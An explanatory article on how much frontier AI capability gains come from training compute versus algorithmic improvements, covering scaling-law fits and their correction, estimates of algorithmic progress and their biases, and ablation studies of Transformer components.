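# What drives frontier AI capability gains, and what interpretability and weight editing have added

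## What counts as a capability gain and how its causes are measured

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text and that can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Each new one combines more computing power, better training methods, better data and a great deal of engineering. A smaller group of researchers tries to find out what goes on inside the networks, and sometimes changes them by hand. Measuring how much computing power, better methods, engineering and understanding of the network each contribute when a new model beats the last one requires a common unit, and most researchers in the area use computing power.

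### How developers train a language model

A neural network chains together many simple mathematical operations on numbers that represent words. Its output also depends on another set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Nobody knows how to choose good weights in advance, so developers start with random ones, give the network a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares the trained network to a tomato plant whose gardener has watered it and weeded around it but still has no idea how it works.

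Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights for each input, so they change with the prompt.

Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers average this over a long text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. No model reaches zero on real text, because the next word is not fully predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of data or training compute.

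Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Training a model with three billion weights on 55 billion tokens of text thus takes about 10^21 FLOP, which is small by current standards.

Pre-training, in which the model learns from text, has traditionally taken most of the compute. Post-training then shapes what the model does with what it has learned. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after pre-training and found that the fine-tuning typically cost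 less than 1% as much as the original training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have since made post-training far more important. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, notes in its newsletter that developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to establish a trend.

### The compute-equivalent gain

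Capability improvements are measured in units that do not convert into one another. Ten more points on a mathematics test and a slightly lower loss may both be progress, but nobody can tell by inspection which is larger. Davidson and colleagues compared improvements by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. In their method, a model trained with compute C is tested with and without the new technique. They then estimate the compute C′ that the model would have needed to reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

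*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a gain by how much compute a new method saves. If method A needs compute C to reach some level of performance and method A′ reaches the same level with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if A needs 10^21 FLOP and A′ needs 5 × 10^20, the gain is 2. "Method" covers everything except compute, including the network's design, the algorithm that adjusts the weights and the balance between model size and data. The gain is a function of C because some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

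Algorithmic progress applies the same idea over time. It is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute used. A developer who spends 10^21 FLOP on method A′ has, in A's terms, 2 × 10^21 to work with. This bookkeeping fails for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, but only because someone had already paid for the teacher. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can make a cheaper copy of its abilities;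 it does not turn another 10^25 FLOP into a better model. (The term also has a rival meaning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "effective compute" for the research labour that copies of an AI supply when they run on a given stock of chips.)

A compute-equivalent gain is always specific to a particular test. The clearest case in the survey by Davidson and colleagues is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions. Its gain was above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but it showed no gain on many others. A fivefold gain on one benchmark is therefore worth much less than five times the pre-training compute, which would help with nearly everything. The figure also leaves out running costs. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers gave a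 gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at about 200 times the cost per question. Davidson's team took these figures from other people's published results, often as lower bounds, and had little confidence in any single one.

The measure is weakest when a new method does something that the old one could not do with any amount of compute. If method A levels off below the performance of A′, the gain has no finite value. Tadepalli makes a related distinction between efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already does, and capability, the share of AI research tasks that it can do at all. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If he is right, doing old tasks with less compute is a poor substitute for being able to do new ones, and a study that reports only compute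 saved may undercount new abilities.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute as before, with methods that make each unit of compute 10 times as effective. Effective compute has risen 1,000-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In base 10, compute contributes 2 and methods contribute 1, so compute's share is two-thirds. Counting doublings instead, which means using base 2, gives the same share.

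The share of progress credited to one cause depends heavily on the scale used. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, brought about a sevenfold gain, compared with a total gain of about 20,000-fold from all algorithms over nine years. On a plain scale, 7 is 0.035% of 20,000, which would make the most important design change of the period look negligible. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%. Measured the same way, slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute since 2014 came from physical compute.

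These are shares of the inputs. Performance does not rise in a straight line with effective compute, so shares of performance need another method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that Ho's team later adopted. This technique adds the causes in every order and averages what each contributes. For example, suppose more compute alone would cut a model's errors by 10 points, better methods alone by 2, and both together by 20. If compute is added first, compute gets 10 points and methods get 10. If methods are added first, methods get 2 and compute gets 18. The averages are 14 for compute and 6 for methods, so compute's share is 70%.

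Of those 20 points, though, 8 appear only when both causes are present, and the technique assigns half of them to each cause by convention. When one driver enables another, there is no fact about which of them produced the joint part of the gain, so a different convention would be just as legitimate.

Experiments run into the same difficulty. In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component of a system and measure how much performance drops. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small transformers. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four refinements made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when they used individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Both measurements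 were below the prediction, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run far worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Valuing each part of the car by such swaps would credit the parts with more improvement than the whole car achieved.

Compute and methods similarly depend on each other. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the transformer may have mattered partly because it made using more compute worthwhile, in which case some of the gain credited to compute is also due to the transformer. Developers also need compute to find better methods, because they test them in trial runs. This experiment compute is separate from the compute for the final training run. Bottlenecks also limit the gain from improving any one process. If two necessary processes each take half of the training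 compute, eliminating the compute one of them uses only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain must come from the other.

The historical record does little to separate the effects of larger budgets from those of better methods, because the two arrived together. The statistical model used by Ho's team also cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Published results show only what developers did, not how GPT-4 would have turned out with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Epoch AI makes this point about nearly all estimates of this kind. A percentage attributed to compute or algorithms is best read as specific to one accounting rule, period and measure.

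### The yardsticks

Loss is the cleanest measure because it varies smoothly and every language model has one. It is comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text. Even estimates of the unavoidable part of the loss differ, ranging from about 1.7 to 2.0 in the fits that Gundlach and colleagues collect. Loss is also a poor measure of post-training, which can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting web pages. Any measurement in FLOP leaves out methods that keep training stable, or that save time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

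Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what people want from a model. But they become less informative over time, because scores cannot pass 100% and developers can tune a model to well-known tests in ways that do not carry over to real use. Epoch AI guesses that such tuning inflates measured progress only modestly, because models generalise to some extent, but it gives no number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes the more basic criticism that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds, where it fails, or how its abilities extend beyond the test.

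Capability indices are meant to outlast any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines Epoch AI's scores from 41 benchmarks using item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from the whole table of results. The index's ranking of models is fairly trustworthy, but the distances between them are less so because they depend on the S-shaped curve that the method assumes between ability and score. A ten-point gain near the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain near the top. Interpreting an index value requires converting it back into expected benchmark scores.

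Another common measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly software and research work, so a model may have a shorter horizon on other kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues consider both measures flawed. They also warn more generally that a model may improve quickly at narrow, easily checked work, such as optimising code, while its broader abilities lag.

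### Interpretability and weight editing

Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. It is "mechanistic" when it seeks the algorithm that the network runs. Researchers can read all of these numbers, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a brain, but they still have to work out what the numbers do. In a typical experiment, they record the activations of some components on one prompt, insert them while the model processes a second prompt, and check how the output changes. With such methods, researchers have found where a model stores certain facts, and worked out how models do simple arithmetic or retrieve a word from earlier in a sentence. Quanta Magazine also describes awkward surprises, including networks with many separate clusters doing the same job and networks in which other components take over when an experimenter switches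 one off.

Weight editing means choosing specific weights and changing them by a computed formula. In fine-tuning, the training algorithm determines which weights change and by how much. An edit lasts and affects every later prompt, whereas steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A successful edit is weak evidence that anyone understood the mechanism, because researchers have altered a model's knowledge of a concept by changing one part of the model despite strong evidence that the concept was located in another.

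### Two tests for a capability return

The capability return of a line of research is the gain it causes in what a model can do, or the compute it saves. Many interesting findings about networks have no capability return, though they may be valuable for other reasons, such as safety. To count as having a capability return, a finding should pass at least one of two tests.

One way to test whether a technique improves capability is to compare models with and without it, giving both the same compute budget. That budget has to include the compute used by the technique itself, such as for analysing the network, and any extra compute needed each time the model runs. A higher benchmark score after an edit is weak evidence of a capability gain if ordinary fine-tuning on the same budget would have raised the score further, or if the model got worse at everything outside the benchmark.

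The other is a counterfactual contribution, the part of a gain that would have come later or not at all without the credited work. Suppose researchers inspect a network, notice that one component is redundant, and remove it, halving the compute needed for the same loss. That is a gain of 2 at equal compute. But if two other laboratories made the same change that month because they had tried fifty variants and kept the best, the counterfactual contribution of inspecting the network was close to nothing. An insight might also lead engineers to fix their training data a year earlier, a contribution that no controlled comparison would record. Nobody can rerun history without the insight, so the evidence for counterfactual contributions is indirect. It consists of who found the improvement first, what led them to it, and whether people who never looked inside a network also found it.

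## Compute scaling and its share of the gains

Training compute is the easiest driver to measure, and developers can predict fairly well what more of it will do to a model's loss. The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final losses with

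L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a finite amount of training text. These terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

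*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that those constants were wrong. The team reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Part of the discrepancy arose because Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest arose because the original fitting program stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. This also explains why the original error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

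The correction matters most for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the original paper and with the model Hoffmann's team later trained.

### What 100 times more compute buys

At 20 tokens per weight, ten times the weights and ten times the tokens take 100 times the compute. Putting three such models into the corrected formula gives these losses:

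| Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.17 | 0.36 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.89 | 0.07 |

The first hundredfold increase in training compute, C, lowers the loss by 0.20, and the next lowers it by only 0.09. The geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 11.4% to 13.9% and then to 15.2%, with a ceiling of 16.2%. But each hundredfold increase reduces the loss above E by the same proportion. When developers split the budget well, this loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.18), so a hundredfold increase leaves about 44% of it, and halving it takes roughly 50 times the compute.

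A small change in loss can still mean a large change in what a model can do, so diminishing returns in loss are poor evidence of diminishing returns in usefulness. Hoffmann's team tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Hoffmann's team measured 67.6% for Chinchilla and 60.0% for Gopher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The two models also differed slightly in training algorithm and data mix, so the better split of compute between weights and training tokens may not explain the whole difference.

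Developers no longer follow the ratio of 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-3, from 2020, at 1.7 tokens per weight and Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, at about 1,875. The formula gives a model with Llama 3 8B's size and amount of training text a loss of 2.02, which is worse than Chinchilla's even though training it takes more compute. But running it takes about a ninth as much compute per token as running Chinchilla, so a company with millions of users may accept the extra training compute to save on every answer. The ratio of 20 is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

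### How far the curve can be trusted

The advice to increase model size and training tokens together has held up in several checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis and found that its guidance still held. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the same figure and estimated that the best model size grows with compute C as about C^0.50. The confidence interval on that exponent was more than forty times as wide as the published one, in line with the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues.

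Predictions for much larger compute budgets are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the formula by the usual method to four sets of training runs from the literature. They then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and used them to extrapolate to budgets up to 300 times larger. Depending on the dataset, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

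Some of that disagreement arises because the usual fitting method did not find the best constants. But on a synthetic dataset, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. The last row of the table above is this kind of extrapolation, since the runs behind the formula used at most about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens.

### The growth of training compute

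Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 850 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, five more years at the same pace would multiply training compute by about 3,000.

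This pace may not last. About a third of the scaling since 2018 came from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI, and an end to that trend could slow overall growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster or spread runs across more data centres. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, their share of new chips doubles annually, which cannot continue for long.

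A new flagship model can use less training compute than its predecessor. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series, Yafah Edelman and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. OpenAI had concentrated instead on post-training a smaller model. Edelman and colleagues expected GPT-6 to need more compute again, so they did not see the drop as the end of scaling.

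The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was the most likely reason. If he is right, the long-run correlation between compute and capability does not reliably predict the gains in any single year.

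### Compute after pre-training

Hoffmann's formula covers only pre-training, but developers now spend compute in two other places that affect what a model can do.

Reinforcement learning takes compute because the model has to write many attempts at each problem. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in training. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 100,000 problems. The writing alone takes about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of what pre-training would take at 20 tokens per weight. With more problems, longer attempts and repeated passes, it can take about as much compute as pre-training. A smaller model needs less compute for each attempt, which helps explain why OpenAI might choose one for GPT-5.

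Models also use compute to reason before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 20 times as much compute per question as one that writes 500. This extra compute can raise the model's score, but it isn't counted in the training budget. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also depend on each other, because a model has to learn how to use the extra tokens.

Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025, in the same Epoch AI series, that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. This gain is hard to assign to either compute or methods, because the reinforcement learning behind it is a method whose main effect is to let developers make good use of more compute. The main studies of compute's share leave reasoning models out, so they miss the gain. A study that included them but counted only pre-training compute would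 attribute the whole gain to methods.

### Compute's share from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scale from those of better methods in the pre-training of language models. They collected results from about 200 papers, ran 25 evaluations themselves and ended up with 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they had a publication date, a number of weights, a number of training tokens and a loss on one of three standard collections of English text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). They then added time to Hoffmann's formula:

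L = (A/N^α) · e^(−r(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−s(Y−Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and r and s are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two terms. A model from 2020 thus behaves like a 2015 model with more weights and more data. The equation omits E because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably, and putting it back made little difference.

The rate of algorithmic progress follows from the fitted values α = 0.068, β = 0.040, r = 0.004 and s = 0.036. Better methods have the same effect as doubling the data every (β/s) × ln 2 years, or about nine months. The same calculation with α and r gives almost 12 years for doubling the number of weights. Compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. Ho's team repeated the fit on resampled data and got a median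 of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because r and s differ reliably from zero only in combination, the fit can't reliably separate gains from using data better from gains from using weights better.

They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an even wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Tracking how much compute later models needed to match three well-known older ones gave halving times of roughly 6 to 15 months. The estimate of the general speed is therefore fairly robust, but its uncertainty compounds over time. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 190, while halving every 4.5 months reduces it by a factor of about 17 million.

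Ho's team estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better methods gave a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 4.3 orders of magnitude from methods and 6 from compute, so compute's share is 58%. They describe it as slightly under two-thirds, which is closer to the 62% that seven orders of magnitude from compute would give. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the halving time, which alone could put compute's share anywhere from 45% to 73%. They also never observed a 22,000-fold saving in their data, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything like the compute needed for the comparison.

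Their other calculation used Shapley values. To compare these with logarithmic shares, take again the developer with 100 times the compute and methods worth another factor of 10, and set the starting loss above E at 1. With the same exponent of 0.18, more compute alone would reduce it to 0.44, better methods alone to 0.66, and both together to 0.29. Compute lowers the loss by 0.56 if it comes first and 0.37 if it comes second, an average of 0.47. Methods lower it by 0.34 or 0.15, an average of 0.24. Compute's share of the total reduction is therefore 66%, almost the same as its logarithmic share of two-thirds.

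Ho's team divided the improvement between older and newer models, in twelve pairs, among four drivers: more weights, more data, better use of weights and better use of data. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale (the first two drivers) and 5% to 40% to methods (the other two). Scale accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 81% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 95% from an early transformer from 2018 to GPT-2.

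Most of these figures are higher than the 58%, and the example above suggests that the accounting rule is not the main reason. The 58% is based on the average growth of compute budgets, whereas the pairs end with models such as GPT-3 that were exceptionally large for their time. Ho's team thinks investment in compute outpaced improvements in methods after about 2018, but found no clear sign that methods were improving more slowly.

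### When better developers also have more compute

The formula that includes time assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this cannot be true, and that the error won't necessarily average out, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after smaller experiments show them how good their methods are.

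Suppose the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, which is plausible because both take skilled engineers and money. Better methods and more data both lower their models' loss, but the data set records only the amount of data. The fit therefore attributes both effects to data, and its estimate of β is too high. Because training datasets also grew over the years, the fit attributes less of the improvement to the passage of time, and its estimate of s is too low. The estimated rate of progress in methods, s/β, is therefore too low, and compute's estimated share of the gains is too high.

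The bias could also run the other way. A developer with much better methods may already have the leading model and see no reason to pay for more data, while a weaker rival tries to compensate with scale. The fit would then underestimate β and overestimate the rate of progress in methods. Whitfill found a hint of this in the size of β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed but 0.04 in the fit by Ho's team. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the team's rate of progress is about nine times too fast. Nine years of better methods would then have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three instead of 22,000, and compute's share of the gains would be above 90%.

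Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the low β has another possible explanation. About 80% of the models whose compute is known fall in a range where rival scaling laws have similar slopes, so Ho and colleagues may have been unable to tell a high exponent from a low one. Whitfill also simulated the bias using the actual dates and dataset sizes. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between good methods and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

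In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating" one for his own paper. He still believes that methods improve several-fold a year, because other approaches and individual cases give similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but many of those approaches also rely on models that developers chose to train and publish, so they share the problem. Whitfill proposes fixing this with experiments in which researchers assign compute or methods at random, but these are affordable only for small models.

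### Compute at the frontier

A partial remedy is to estimate how good each developer is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance by MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and converts each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so that a gain near the top of the scale counts for more than the same gain in the middle. Its regression explains the log-odds by training compute, release period (one of three), developer, and a remainder specific to each model.

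Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 50% to 69% or from 90% to 95%. Between the first period and the last, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. DeepSeek gets about 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. These developer figures include any benefit from training on the outputs of another developer's larger model.

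Differences in compute explain only 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and compute, date and developer together leave almost half unexplained. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get about 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Among the best-performing models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the amount of compute.

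That figure explains why the top models stand where they do relative to other models. It does not directly measure growth over time, so it is not the share of progress due to compute. Compute also has no natural zero on a logarithmic scale, so the share of a performance level attributed to compute depends on the starting point.

Comparing two leading models is more useful for explaining growth. The best model's score rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between the developers +0.3, while the model-specific remainder contributed −1.3. Taken literally, these figures mean that compute accounts for more than the whole improvement and that GPT-4.5 used it unusually inefficiently.

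But the compute figure behind that comparison is doubtful. OpenAI has not published one for GPT-4.5, so Mertens's team used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which works out to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the figure Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the gain, and much of the apparent inefficiency disappears.

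Mertens's team also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 the endpoint. Compute contributed +1.5, compared with a rise of about 1.8 implied by the two scores. The contributions listed for this comparison add up to only 1.2, so at least one of them must be wrong. It seems safe to conclude that compute was the main driver of frontier gains in this period, though the exact percentage seems unreliable.

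Compute matters much less for matching an earlier level of performance at lower cost. Among the major developers, the training compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally. A company therefore needs a very large budget to build the best model in the world, but it can rely mainly on better methods to match last year's performance for less.

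Estimating developer effects addresses only part of Whitfill's objection. It controls for lasting differences between companies, but a company may still use the most compute on the models whose methods looked best in small trials. The regression would then attribute the gains from those methods to compute. Mertens's team also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while they reason. When the team included these models, compute remained the largest driver of progress at the frontier, but its share shrank.

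## Algorithmic research and what it has contributed

Ho and colleagues inferred that better methods had produced a 22,000-fold gain, without examining any particular method. Gundlach and colleagues instead took well-known inventions from the same period, 2012 to 2023, measured how much training compute each one saves, and tried to account for the full gain by combining the savings. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They argue that most of the remainder comes from two changes that save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger.

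### What individual changes are worth

Gundlach's team started with a Transformer with only 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older or competing version and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all of them reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the activations before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
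| Adjusting the weights with AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each weight, instead of with one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Encoding each token's position by rotation instead of by adding sine waves | 1.44 |
| A newer nonlinear function inside each block (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

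No single change doubled efficiency. The gains overlap, so all the changes the team tested, including the switch from an LSTM, together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold at this scale.

They then included rough figures from other people's work for three improvements that are hard to test in a tiny model: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token), 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

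### Two changes that pay off more at scale

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer uses attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. Gundlach's team studied how the difference between them changes with scale by training three families of models with up to 29 million weights: LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers with four components reverted to older versions. For each family, they assumed an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest as A·C^(−a), where C is training compute. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for retro Transformers and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

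A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. If a modern Transformer reaches some loss with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39, a little more than doubling with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The fitted curves give a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives a gain of 77.

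The retro and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach's team treats the gain between them as constant. This is a fair approximation, but over the extrapolation from the size of their experiments to the budgets of 2023, the small difference in exponents would roughly double the value of the post-2017 refinements.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 for the same increase in compute. Later work traced Kaplan's error to using very small test models, not counting the weights that represent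 the vocabulary, and using a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

Gundlach's team calculated the gain from this change without training any models, by putting Kaplan's recommendation into Hoffmann's formula to see how much compute it wastes. Correcting the recommendation saves compute by a small factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23 FLOP. The team takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that budget, Kaplan's recommendation leads to a model with 50 billion weights trained on only 43 billion tokens.

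Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs. These two factors may explain why it lasted two years.

At the 2023 budget, the pieces combine as follows:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
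| Kaplan's allocation to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. "Everything else" is mostly the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which the team took from the literature. The refinements they tested themselves contribute a factor of only about 1.3 after allowing for overlap.

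The 3.7 depends on the original constants in Hoffmann's formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed to be wrong. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives a little over 2. The total would stay the same, because the team compared LSTMs with Transformers that already used the better allocation, then divided by 3.7 to get 352. Dividing by the smaller number would raise the 352 to about 600, and the two changes together would still make up 88%.

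A total gain of 3,360-fold works out to 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for Ho's 22,000. Gundlach's team suggests that data selection, better tokenizers and many small inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5. But the gap may not need explaining, since 3,360 lies well inside the wide confidence interval around Ho's estimate.

### How much the small experiments can support

The largest of these training runs used on the order of 10^17 FLOP, and the whole set took three days on eight V100 chips, which were already old. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from there to budgets about 100,000 times larger. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho broadly accepts their argument but calls the extrapolation heroic. He also points out that scale-dependence may change with scale, so a gap between two slopes at 10^17 FLOP need not persist at 10^22.

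The estimated total gain depends heavily on the slopes. In a sensitivity test, the team kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that the gain is concentrated in them is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

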